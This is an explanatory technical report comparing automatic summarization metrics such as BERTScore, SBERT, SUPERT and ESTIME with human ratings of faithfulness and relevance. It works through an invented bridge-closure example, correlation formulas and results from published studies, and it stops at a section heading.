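# How well automatic metrics tell hallucination from poor relevance in summaries: BERTScore, SBERT, SUPERT and COMET against human judgement

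## Hallucinated, missing and irrelevant content, and how a metric is tested against human ratings

Automatic summarization turns a source document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. Extractive systems copy sentences from the source. Abstractive systems reword it, and can introduce claims that the source doesn't support. Checking summaries by hand is slow, so researchers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that give each summary a score. This report covers four of them. BERTScore matches individual words by meaning, SBERT compares whole sentences, SUPERT builds a substitute reference summary from the source, and COMET was developed for machine translation, where it predicts how people would rate a translation. How far these scores can be trusted depends on how well they agree with human ratings, which depends in turn on what researchers asked the readers to rate.

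### Three faults in one small example

Four summaries of this invented source will come up repeatedly: "The council voted to close the bridge for six months of repairs costing $4 million. The mayor opened a bakery the same day."

- The good summary: "The council voted to close the bridge for six months of repairs costing $4 million."
- The nine-months summary: "The council voted to close the bridge for nine months of repairs costing $4 million."
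- The bare-vote summary: "The council voted."
- The bakery summary: "The mayor opened a bakery."

The nine-months summary contains a hallucination under either of two published definitions. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if any span of its words lacks support in the source. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences from the source do not count. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that the source does not contain, such as a clause dating the bridge to 1931. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) use a slightly different distinction in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of ways to evaluate faithfulness. In theirs, contradictions are intrinsic, and content that is unverifiable or fabricated is extrinsic. "Nine months"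 is hard to place in either category because it contradicts the source, but the word "nine" does not appear there.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in a summary, whether or not it is true. If the bridge does date from 1931, the added clause is true but still a hallucination, because the source doesn't support it. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and argue for tolerating it where it makes a summary better. Their annotators checked 2,500 pairs of a BBC article and a one-sentence summary, and were strictly instructed to ignore the general quality of the writing. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, most of them extrinsic. Over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false, so few would qualify for this tolerance.

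By that standard, the bare-vote and bakery summaries are fully faithful. Both are weak on relevance, the degree to which a summary contains the important content of the source and little else. The bare-vote summary leaves out the bridge, the length of the closure and the cost, so it has low coverage. The bakery summary's only sentence is about something unimportant, so it lacks focus and also misses everything important. Adding that sentence to the good summary would reduce only its focus, because nothing important would be missing but half the sentences would be irrelevant.

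### What annotators actually rate

Some recent schemes score these faults separately by counting facts and sentences. *DUALVIEW* (2026) repeats the definitions used in MSumBench, a set of scored summaries. Completeness is the fraction of the source's key facts that at least one summary sentence covers. Conciseness is the fraction of summary sentences that contain at least one key fact, and faithfulness is the fraction that contain no factual errors. Suppose the bridge story has four key facts: the vote, the closure, its length and the cost.

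| Summary | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4/4 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Nine months | 3/4 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Bare vote | 1/4 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Bakery | 0/4 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Good, plus the bakery sentence | 4/4 | 1/2 | 2/2 |

Even here, the faults overlap in one case. The summary that says "nine months" loses a quarter of its completeness because it gives the wrong length of closure and so omits the correct one.

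The best-known scheme is coarser. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked raters to score each summary for consistency and relevance, along with two aspects of writing quality. Consistency is close to faithfulness. The source must entail every statement in the summary, and raters were to take points off for hallucinated facts. Relevance is the selection of important content. The instructions on the rating screen were to consider whether the summary contained "all and only" the important aspects of the article, so one score covers both omission and irrelevance.

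Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages*, suggest reading SummEval's relevance as the harmonic mean of focus and coverage. Raters don't calculate this, but we can do so by counting facts. The bare-vote summary has a focus of 1 and a coverage of 1/4, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.4. Suppose another summary, of a longer version of the story, contains all four key facts and twelve trivial ones. Its focus is 1/4 and its coverage is 1, so its harmonic mean is also 0.4. An editor couldn't tell from this score whether a summary needs more facts or fewer. *VoxSumm* (2026), a study of spoken news, still uses the SummEval wording as part of the prompt for a language model that acts as judge. The model gives one score from 1 to 5 based on both how well a summary covers the main points and how much irrelevant or redundant information it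 contains.

Omissions can lower consistency ratings too. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that the SummEval instructions also ask whether a summary reproduces *all* facts accurately. A rater who takes "all" literally could mark the bare-vote summary down for consistency, although it contains no error. Lamsiyah and colleagues' definition of faithfulness has the same ambiguity, since it lists omitting alongside adding and contradicting. In this report, omission lowers only coverage.

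Koto and his co-authors separate focus from coverage, but they judge both against a summary written by a person. *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020) introduced this arrangement, measuring faithfulness against the source, and focus and coverage as precision and recall against the reference summary. For the 2021 study, raters saw two texts and marked on a slider how much of the information in the second they could also find in the first. Swapping the two texts turned a focus question into a coverage question. The researchers argue that rating against whole articles is more complicated and has produced poor annotations in the past. However, when focus is judged against a reference summary, a low score can come from either a hallucination or a digression. With the good summary as the reference, "nine months" counts against focus because the reference does not contain it.

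In *SEAHORSE* (2023), a dataset of 96,000 rated summaries in six languages, raters compared each summary with the source article and saw no reference summary. They answered yes, no or unsure to a series of questions. The attribution question, whether all the information in the summary comes from the article, corresponds to faithfulness, and the main ideas question corresponds to coverage. None of the questions isolates irrelevant content. Conciseness is the closest to focus, but the instructions told raters that a summary with unattributable information, or without the main points, could not be a concise representation of the article. In more than 99% of the cases where a rater answered no on attribution or main ideas, the same rater answered no on conciseness.

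"Conciseness" is an especially ambiguous label, so a metric's correlation with it means little to a reader who hasn't seen the annotation guidelines. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, annotators look at one fact from the generated minutes and decide whether the writer of the human minutes thought it worth recording, so the label there means focus. In the guidelines of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), it mainly means brevity and a lack of repetition, though a summary with off-topic content can't get a top score.

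Raters may also find it easier to agree on narrow questions. The two annotators in the minutes study reached chance-corrected agreement of about 0.8 on all three criteria (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level). SEAHORSE raters, who judged whole summaries, reached between 0.40 and 0.47 on attribution, main ideas and conciseness. The texts, raters and agreement statistics all differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But no metric can be expected to match human ratings closely when the raters disagree.

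### What a metric compares the summary with

A reference-based metric compares the summary with one or more reference summaries. ROUGE, long the default, counts the words or word sequences they share. If the good summary is the reference, the nine-months summary shares 14 of its 15 words with it and scores very well. A reference-free metric needs only the source and the summary, so it works on documents that nobody has summarized by hand. Many faithfulness metrics are reference-free, and they often use an entailment checker, a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. Other reference-free methods answer the same questions from both texts and compare the answers, or use a large language model to score the summary.

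Reference summaries have faults too. In SummEval, experts gave the original references an average of 4.47 out of 5 for consistency, lower than 14 of the 17 systems in the same table. Fabbri and colleagues attributed the low scores to fragments of click-bait and links to other stories that appeared in the references but not in the articles.

### Correlation, worked by hand

To test a metric, researchers calculate the correlation coefficient between its scores and human ratings of the same summaries. The coefficient runs from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement). Here are invented numbers for the bridge summaries.

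| Summary | Metric score | Human relevance | Human faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Nine months | 0.8 | 4 | 2 |
| Bare vote | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Bakery | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

Kendall's tau looks only at order. Four summaries make six pairs, and for each pair one asks whether the metric and the humans prefer the same member. On relevance they agree about all six, so tau is (6 − 0)/6 = 1. Faithfulness is messier, because the humans gave three summaries the same mark. The usual variant, tau-b, handles such ties with the formula

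τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in opposite order, T the number tied only in the metric and U the number tied only in the human ratings. The metric and the humans agree that the good summary beats the nine-months one, so P = 1. The metric wrongly places the nine-months summary above both the bare-vote and the bakery summaries, so Q = 2. The other three pairs are human ties, so U = 3 and T = 0. Tau is then (1 − 2)/√(3 × 6), or about −0.24.

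Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the gaps as well, and measures how close the points are to a straight line. Its numerator multiplies the metric score's difference from its column average by the human score's difference from its own, then adds up these products across the summaries. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. For relevance this gives 1.7/√(0.30 × 10) = 0.98, slightly below 1 because the metric puts the summaries in the same order as the human ratings but doesn't space them in quite the same proportions. For faithfulness the correlation is −0.42, so the same four metric scores that follow the human ratings of relevance almost exactly tend to fall as the ratings of faithfulness rise.

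A third coefficient, Spearman's, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. The choice among the three depends on how much it should matter when a metric misorders items that are nearly equal. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), the WMT competition for translation metrics moved to Pearson for comparing whole systems in 2014 because the rank-based coefficients heavily penalize a metric for misordering systems whose scores barely differ.

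### Whole systems or single summaries

How one groups the scores before correlating them can also change the result a great deal. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) describe the two usual ways in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. For a system-level correlation, one averages each system's metric scores and human ratings over all the articles, then correlates the two lists of averages. For a summary-level correlation, one correlates metric scores with human ratings across the systems' summaries of each article, then averages the coefficients over all the articles.

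Suppose raters give systems A, B and C the marks 5, 3 and 1 on each of two articles. A metric scores them 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 on the first article, and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 on the second. Its averages are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.30, in the same order as the humans' averages, so the system-level tau is 1. Within each article, however, the metric puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order, so the summary-level tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The averages hide these mistakes because they cancel out. This metric would be fine for choosing which system to use but poor for choosing which of three summaries to show a reader. Catching a hallucination in a particular text also depends on judging individual summaries.

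Studies use "summary level" to mean different things. Some pool all summaries of all articles and compute a single correlation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared twelve measures, combining four ways of grouping the data with three correlation coefficients. On SummEval, no two measures ranked the 32 metrics in exactly the same order, and changing the grouping altered the order more than changing the coefficient did. Across six datasets, pooled Pearson correlation was best at telling metrics apart and gave the most stable rankings, while system-level grouping was worst at both. Correlations from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same grouping and the same coefficient.

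### SummEval, the usual testing ground

Many of the older correlations for these metrics come from SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues picked 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with bullet-point highlights that serve as references, and gathered the summaries that existing systems had written for them. The sources disagree on the number of systems. The paper's text gives 16, but its table of human ratings lists 17. The release page, *Summarization Repository* (2020), lists 16 models and 1,600 summaries, but also records a later update of the ratings file "to include all models from paper". The published system-level coefficients fit 17 systems, which make 136 pairs, because the tau values for consistency and relevance are all multiples of 1/136. If a single pair changes order, tau changes by about 0.015.

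Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well the sentences hang together), consistency, fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance. The crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts', so Fabbri and colleagues tested the metrics against the experts alone. The experts' agreement was only 0.41 after the first round, but rose to 0.71 after a second, in which they reviewed their larger disagreements and could see each other's scores. They still differed most on relevance and coherence.

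Each article has 11 references, the original and ten more from crowd workers. A reference-based metric therefore has many more possible matches than in ordinary use, where one reference is typical.

The consistency ratings are bunched, with 12 of the 17 systems averaging 4.8 or higher and only two below 4. Much of the ranking for faithfulness therefore depends on tiny gaps between systems that seldom made a mistake. Relevance ratings are more evenly spread, from 3.15 to 4.27, but their correlations with metrics are also uncertain. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the system-level tau between relevance and ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words. That range is compatible with both a useless metric and an excellent one. Using the metrics to score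 the systems on all 11,490 test articles, while keeping human ratings for only 100, narrowed such intervals on SummEval by about half on average. They also argue that the standard test is too easy because it includes many pairs of systems that differ widely in quality. In the papers they surveyed, a typical new system improved on the old one by half a point of ROUGE-1, the single-word version. For gaps smaller than that, ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human preference.

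The dataset is also old, with systems that date from 2017 to 2019. Four are extractive, including a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article, and the most advanced are models such as BART, T5 and Pegasus. All of them predate the large language models that write summaries today, and this change may matter for the metrics. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) cites evidence that people substantially prefer summaries from a prompted model such as GPT-3 to those from earlier systems trained specifically for the task, even though the GPT-3 summaries get much lower ROUGE scores. It therefore tests 14 metrics again, on seven datasets from five domains.

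## BERTScore: matching the words of a summary to the source or to a reference

Like ROUGE, BERTScore matches the words of one text to those of another, but it gives partial credit for different words with similar meanings. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, show why this is needed with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR, two older translation metrics that mostly count shared words, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second sentence means the same as the reference. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on machine translations and image captions, not on summaries. It can compare any two texts, however, so researchers can score a summary against either a reference or its source, and the results depend heavily on which they choose.

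### From tokens to a score

BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that tokens with similar meanings get similar lists. These embeddings are contextual, which means they depend on the surrounding words, so "close" gets different numbers in "close the bridge" and "close to the bridge". Each layer of the model produces its own set of embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues chose which to use by testing the layers on translation data. For English they use RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 24 layers, and for most other languages a multilingual version of BERT.

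The next step is a table of similarities, with a row for every token in the summary and a column for every token in the comparison text. Each cell holds the cosine similarity of two embeddings,

sim(s, c) = (s · c) / (‖s‖ ‖c‖),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Here is part of the table for the nine-months summary (rows) and its source (columns). The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

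| | close | six | months | repairs | bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| nine | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| months | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| repairs | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Each token then gets its best match in the other text, even if another token has the same match. Precision is the average of these best matches over the summary's tokens, and recall is the average over the comparison text's tokens. With m tokens in the summary and n in the comparison text, the formulas are

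P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(sᵢ, cⱼ)

R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(sᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For the small table, precision is the average of the highest number in each row, (0.98 + 0.86 + 0.98 + 0.98)/4 = 0.95. Recall is the average of the highest number in each column, (0.98 + 0.86 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.40)/5 = 0.84. Recall is lower because nothing in the summary resembles "bakery". F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.89.

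The wrong word lowers the score very little because "nine" and "six" are both small numbers that come before "months", and embeddings capture this kind of similarity. Averaging over the full sentence shrinks the loss further. If the other 14 words all match at 0.98, precision is (14 × 0.98 + 0.86)/15 = 0.972, while the good summary, with all 15 words at 0.98, gets 0.980. A token whose best match drops by d lowers precision by d/m, where m is the number of tokens in the summary, so the same mistake in a 60-word summary would lower precision by only 0.002.

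A harmless paraphrase can easily lower BERTScore more than a wrong number does. Suppose another summary correctly says "six months" but uses "decided" instead of "voted" and "shut" instead of "close", and each of these words matches its counterpart at 0.90. Its precision is 0.969, so it ranks below the summary with the wrong number.

Zhang and colleagues offer two optional adjustments, but neither solves this problem. One gives more weight to rare tokens. The weight of a token w is

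idf(w) = −log(share of reference sentences that contain w),

so "the" counts for almost nothing and "bakery" for a lot. "Nine" would probably count for more than it does in a plain average, but so would "council", "bridge" and "repairs", which all match well. The other adjustment makes the scores easier to read, because in practice they fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues estimate a floor, b, by averaging the scores of a million random pairs of sentences, and then replace each score x with (x − b)/(1 − b). With an invented floor of 0.80, the scores of 0.972 and 0.980 become 0.86 and 0.90. The gap looks wider, but every other gap widens in the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change.

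### What each direction should detect

BERTScore precision measures how well the words of the summary match words in the comparison text, and recall measures how well the words of the comparison text match words in the summary. A low value of either therefore means something different when the comparison text is the source than when it is a reference.

- Low precision against the source suggests hallucination, because some words in the summary have no good match in the document. The bare-vote and bakery summaries should both score high here, since they are faithful.
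- Low precision against a reference suggests poor focus. The bakery summary should do badly, because a sensible reference wouldn't mention the bakery. A hallucinated word lowers this score too.
- Low recall against a reference suggests poor coverage, as in the bare-vote summary.
- Recall against the source is harder to interpret. Even an ideal summary leaves out most of the document, and a longer summary will tend to score higher simply because it has more words to match.

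F1 combines precision and recall, so a low F1 against a reference doesn't show whether the summary left something out or digressed. The same is true of a low relevance rating in SummEval.

### FFCI: a separate score for each fault

FFCI, a framework by Koto and colleagues, measures focus with BERTScore precision and coverage with BERTScore recall. To measure faithfulness, it computes the BERTScore F1 between each summary sentence and every source sentence, averages the three highest scores for each summary sentence, and then averages these results over the whole summary. Koto and colleagues keep three matches because one summary sentence can combine facts from several places in the article.

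They tested the faithfulness score on 2,000 of the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated from the XSum collection. Ordinary BERTScore had a Pearson correlation with the human judgements of 0.13 against the reference and −0.03 against the source as a whole. Working sentence by sentence raised the correlation with the source to 0.18, and a different model and layer (layer 10 of RoBERTa-base) raised it to 0.48. QAGS, a slower question-answering method, reached 0.25. Working sentence by sentence also raised ROUGE-1's correlation from −0.05 to 0.36.

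The rise from 0.18 to 0.48 probably overstates the improvement a new user could expect. Koto and colleagues searched the layers of 19 models for the best correlation and reported that correlation on the same summaries. They picked the layer with the best average rank across four summarizers, which gives some protection against a lucky fit, but they had no unseen data to check it on. Their baseline may also have been unusually weak. It uses layer 24 of RoBERTa-large, which they describe as the recommended setting, but *SUMMVIS* (Vig, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a tool for inspecting summaries, gives layer 17 as BERTScore's default. In Koto and colleagues' search, layer 13 of that model worked best.

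For focus and coverage, raters judged 540 summaries, written by two systems for articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Correlations were calculated separately for each system on each collection, giving four for focus and four for coverage. With the baseline settings, BERTScore precision correlated with focus at 0.41 to 0.55, and recall with coverage at 0.36 to 0.58. ROUGE-1 did better in all eight cases. Another search over models and layers selected layer 29 of GPT-2 XL for focus and layer 4 for coverage. This raised the correlations to 0.58 to 0.67 for focus and 0.62 to 0.70 for coverage, and BERTScore beat ROUGE-1 in all eight cases, although once by only 0.625 to 0.623. The caution about searching and testing on the same data applies here too.

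These correlations are higher than the one for faithfulness, but the task suits a matching metric better. The raters looked for information shared by two short texts, which is close to what BERTScore calculates. Faithfulness is harder to measure this way because a summary can closely match an article that does not support it.

### The source in place of the reference

In *DocAsRef*, Bao, Tu and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler change, only replacing BERTScore's usual reference with the whole source document. They tested this on SummEval and on Newsroom, another set of rated news summaries, which has ratings for informativeness and relevance but not consistency. These are their Spearman correlations for single summaries, with RoBERTa-large as the model.

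| BERTScore | SummEval consistency | SummEval relevance | Newsroom informativeness | Newsroom relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, reference | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Precision, source | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Recall, reference | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Recall, source | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| F1, reference | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| F1, source | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

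Precision has almost no correlation with consistency when measured against a reference, and a modest one when measured against the source. Against the source it also does better than recall, as expected of a measure of unsupported words. The gains from using the source are much larger on Newsroom, but they have less to do with hallucination than with the quality of the references, some of which are only one sentence long. Newsroom is also an easier test because it covers just seven systems, which differ clearly in quality.

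The choice of model affects how well BERTScore does on consistency relative to relevance. Bao and colleagues tested versions of each model with extra training on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. With this training, RoBERTa-large's precision against the source rose from 0.32 to 0.39 on consistency and fell slightly on relevance, from 0.38 to 0.36. DeBERTa-large, another relative of BERT, reached 0.40 on consistency after the same training, but only 0.29 on relevance. Bao and colleagues quote 0.43 on both criteria from a 2023 study that used ChatGPT as the judge.

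Several other changes made little difference or did harm. Giving rare tokens more weight lowered the SummEval correlations of RoBERTa-base from 0.31 to 0.30 on consistency and from 0.32 to 0.28 on relevance. Comparing summaries with only the opening part of the article, where news stories usually put the main facts, made nearly every metric worse. Matching whole sentences instead of tokens rarely helped, apart from a slight gain on consistency.

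Precision against the source correlates with relevance, which is surprising. The bare-vote and bakery summaries would both get nearly perfect scores, since all their words come from the source. Bao and colleagues suggest that the language model acts as an implicit summarizer because it gives more attention to important tokens. They think extraneous content in a summary changes the context of all its words, making them less similar even to identical words in the source. They don't test this explanation directly.

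Results from Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, suggest another possibility. They were testing their own metric, based on the probabilities that a summarization model assigns to the words of a summary, but also ran BERTScore against both references and sources. Besides SummEval, they used two sets of factuality ratings, FRANK, with 2,246 summaries, and one collected for QAGS, with 470. Both include summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human ratings of factuality or consistency.

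| Ratings | Precision, reference | Precision, source | Recall, reference | Recall, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval consistency (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| FRANK, XSum | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| QAGS, XSum | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

On CNN/DailyMail, comparing summaries with the source instead of the reference helped in every case, so Bao and colleagues' result on consistency is not limited to one experiment. On XSum the benefit mostly disappeared, which fits the correlation of −0.03 that Koto and colleagues found there when they used the whole source. A likely reason is that systems trained on CNN/DailyMail copy long passages, while XSum summaries are much more abstractive. In a mostly copied summary, a word without a close match in the article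 may well be a mistake. When every summary rewords the article, even faithful summaries contain many imperfect matches, which makes them hard to tell from unfaithful ones.

Two other results from Son and colleagues suggest the same thing. First, a simple measure of copying, based on how many of a summary's four-word sequences are absent from the article, reached 0.22 on SummEval consistency, 0.28 on the CNN/DailyMail part of FRANK and 0.39 on that of QAGS. BERTScore against the source did about as well, and the two measures correlated with each other at more than 0.6. Second, recall against the source did better than precision on FRANK and QAGS, although recall does not directly measure unsupported words. Longer summaries match more of the source, and summary length alone had a correlation of almost 0.19 on both datasets. So at least some of BERTScore's success on CNN/DailyMail may come from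 copying and length, which happen to correlate with accuracy in those summaries.

### When an invented name matches better than a correct word

The bridge example assumes that "nine" would match "six" closely. Vig and colleagues found a real case of this kind, involving names, in CNN/DailyMail. A summary by the PEGASUS system copied several sentences from an article and then inserted the name "David Wheeler", which does not appear in the article. The reference summary also contained a name that was missing from the article, "Timothy Winslow". Vig and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the reference had seen that name in information left out of the dataset, such as a byline.

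They then looked at individual matches between the reference and the generated summaries. The factually correct word "man", from another system's summary, best matched "Timothy", with a similarity of 0.21. A second "man" scored only 0.02. "David" also best matched "Timothy", but with a similarity of 0.28, and "Wheeler" scored 0.28 as well. A third system invented the name "Don McCullagh", whose two words scored 0.34 and 0.31. BERTScore thus scored wrong names higher than a correct description, apparently because one name resembles another.

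This example comes from a single article, and the effect wasn't uniform even there. Another invented name, "Farai Sevenzo", got negative similarities of −0.43 and −0.12, which Vig and colleagues think may reflect biases about names in the embeddings. They also compared the summary with a reference. If they had compared it with the article instead, there would have been no "Timothy" for "David" to match, although any other name in an article could be matched in the same way.

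### ESTIME: counting mismatches

In *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings*, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021) use the same kind of embeddings, but their metric, ESTIME, counts the places where the best match is a different word instead of averaging the similarities.

1. It hides a token and has BERT produce an embedding for the gap from the surrounding words. It does this for every token in the summary and in the source, hiding every eighth token at a time.
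2. For each embedding from the summary, it finds the most similar embedding from the source.
3. It compares the two hidden tokens. If they differ, it adds one to the count of inconsistencies.

In the false summary "The mayor voted to close the bridge," the best match for the hidden word "mayor" is probably the gap left by "council" in the source, because the surrounding text is very similar. The two words differ, so ESTIME counts a mismatch. BERTScore would give partial credit because a mayor and a council have much in common.

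The nine-months summary is a harder case because Vasilyev and Bohannon's text and pseudocode differ. In the text, they say that they check only summary tokens that also occur in the source. ESTIME would then skip "nine", and could register the error only if it disturbed the matches of neighbouring words. The pseudocode has no such restriction, so "nine" would always count as a mismatch because it does not occur in the source, but so would "shut" in a faithful paraphrase.

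On the 1,600 SummEval summaries, ESTIME had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with consistency, against 0.06 to 0.16 for the three versions of BERTScore with references. Its correlation with relevance was only 0.14, far below that of BERTScore recall. Vasilyev and Bohannon expected this, since a metric that only checks what is in the summary doesn't measure what is missing. They didn't run BERTScore against the source, so their comparison changes both the text that summaries are compared with and the scoring method. Bao and colleagues later got between 0.32 and 0.40 on consistency by using the source and changing the language model, while still averaging similarities. The two papers' figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of ESTIME's advantage came from using the source.

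ESTIME's advantage on single summaries also disappeared at system level. When Vasilyev and Bohannon averaged the scores of each of the 16 systems, ESTIME's correlation with consistency was 0.76 or 0.82, depending on the layer used, while BERTScore recall against references reached 0.89.

In a second experiment, Vasilyev and Bohannon copied 2,000 human-written summaries from CNN/DailyMail and planted errors by replacing three words in each copy with plausible alternatives chosen by a language model. The damaged summaries still read smoothly. The better version of ESTIME had a correlation of 0.17 with the presence of errors, the highest of the reference-free metrics they tried. The others ranged from 0.04 to 0.11. Even 0.17 is far too weak for sorting sound summaries from damaged ones. They had predicted that human summaries would be harder, because machine-written ones often reproduce long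 spans of the source and human writers vary their wording more.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of BERTScore use newer summarizers or new kinds of errors, but they rarely compare human ratings with BERTScore precision against the source, the version of the score that matters most for hallucination.

The most favourable verdict on BERTScore comes from *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026), which covers summaries of three genres of document by small versions of Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen. It calls BERTScore the most stable and trustworthy of its metrics, and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, the least stable. But the study had no ratings from experts or users, which it lists as a limitation. Stability is also not necessarily a strength in a hallucination metric, because a score can be stable simply by responding very little to errors, for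 example by changing only 0.008 when a summary gets a number wrong.

Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, collected human ratings for summaries of chat conversations written by Llama 3.1 8B. They split each summary into points, and people rated the faithfulness of each point from 1 to 5. For BERTScore, the researchers paired each point with the most similar point in a human-written summary and averaged the results. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.22, compared with 0.58 for a language model that rated the same points one at a time, with its confidence built into the score. Because BERTScore was calculated against a reference summary, the weak result fits the older evidence and doesn't show how well the metric would have done against the conversation itself.

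*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) provides the clearest test of the two directions. The task is to summarize one political side's view of a topic from a set of articles. People marked the most important passages, and a language model rewrote these as key points. The researchers then built 370 summaries from chosen mixtures of good and bad points, where the bad points either came from the opposing side or reversed what the article said. Every summary therefore has a known score without further rating. Coverage is the share of the article's key points that the summary includes, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's points that are good. A summary with three of an article's four key points and one reversed point scores 3/4 on both.

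Ri and colleagues set out to test reference-free measures, so BERTScore presumably compared the summaries with their source articles. Recall had a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with coverage and −0.03 with faithfulness, while precision had correlations of 0.07 with coverage and 0.37 with faithfulness. The two scores thus separated poor coverage from unfaithfulness much as expected from their formulas, and more cleanly than on SummEval, where both scores correlate with both kinds of rating. The planted errors were large, though. Reversing a whole point usually changes more words than replacing "six" with "nine", which gave BERTScore more differences to detect.

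Even so, dedicated checkers were clearly better at faithfulness. AlignScore reached a correlation of 0.65, a prompted language model 0.71, and MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to verify claims against a document, 0.58. Ri and colleagues also counted how often each metric gave the better of two summaries of the same article the higher score, where chance is 50%. On faithfulness, BERTScore precision did so in 66% of pairs and AlignScore in 77%. On coverage, BERTScore recall did so in 82% and the prompted language model in 74%, although the language model had the higher correlation on coverage, 0.71 against 0.53.

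## SBERT and SUPERT: sentence embeddings and references built from the source

BERTScore averages matches between words. SBERT (Sentence-BERT) gives each sentence a single embedding, so that a program can compare whole sentences. Some researchers have used it to evaluate summaries by measuring how far each summary is from its source, hoping that hallucinations will increase that distance. SUPERT instead uses SBERT's embeddings to compare a summary with a pseudo-reference, a set of sentences picked automatically from the source to stand in for a human-written reference.

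### From a sentence to one vector

BERT can judge the similarity of two sentences by processing them together, but then every pair needs its own run. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) report in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes almost 50 million runs, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor. SBERT processes each sentence once and finishes the same search in about five seconds.

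Like BERTScore, SBERT starts with a contextual embedding for every token. It then averages these embeddings, a step called pooling, to turn a sentence of any length into one vector of fixed length. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of their vectors, the same formula that BERTScore applies to pairs of tokens.

Pooling alone works badly. Reimers and Gurevych tested it on seven datasets in which people had rated how closely two sentences were related. Averaged BERT embeddings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.55 with these ratings, lower than the 0.61 of GloVe, an older set of word embeddings that ignores context. They therefore trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two copies of BERT with identical weights turn the two sentences into vectors u and v, and a small classifier predicts the label from u, v and the differences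 |u − v|. This training raised the mean correlation to 0.75.

SBERT's training data include contradictions, but after training, users drop the classifier and keep only the cosine, which is the same in both directions. This limits SBERT's ability to detect hallucinations, because faithfulness depends on direction. For example, "The council voted to close the bridge" supports "The council voted", but not the reverse.

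Turning each sentence into a vector before comparing it also loses detail. Reimers and Gurevych tested BERT and SBERT on pairs of arguments about a topic absent from the training data. BERT, which processed both arguments together, reached a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, and SBERT reached 0.51. They explain that BERT can compare the two texts word by word, while SBERT has to turn each one into a vector separately.

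### One false fact among ten

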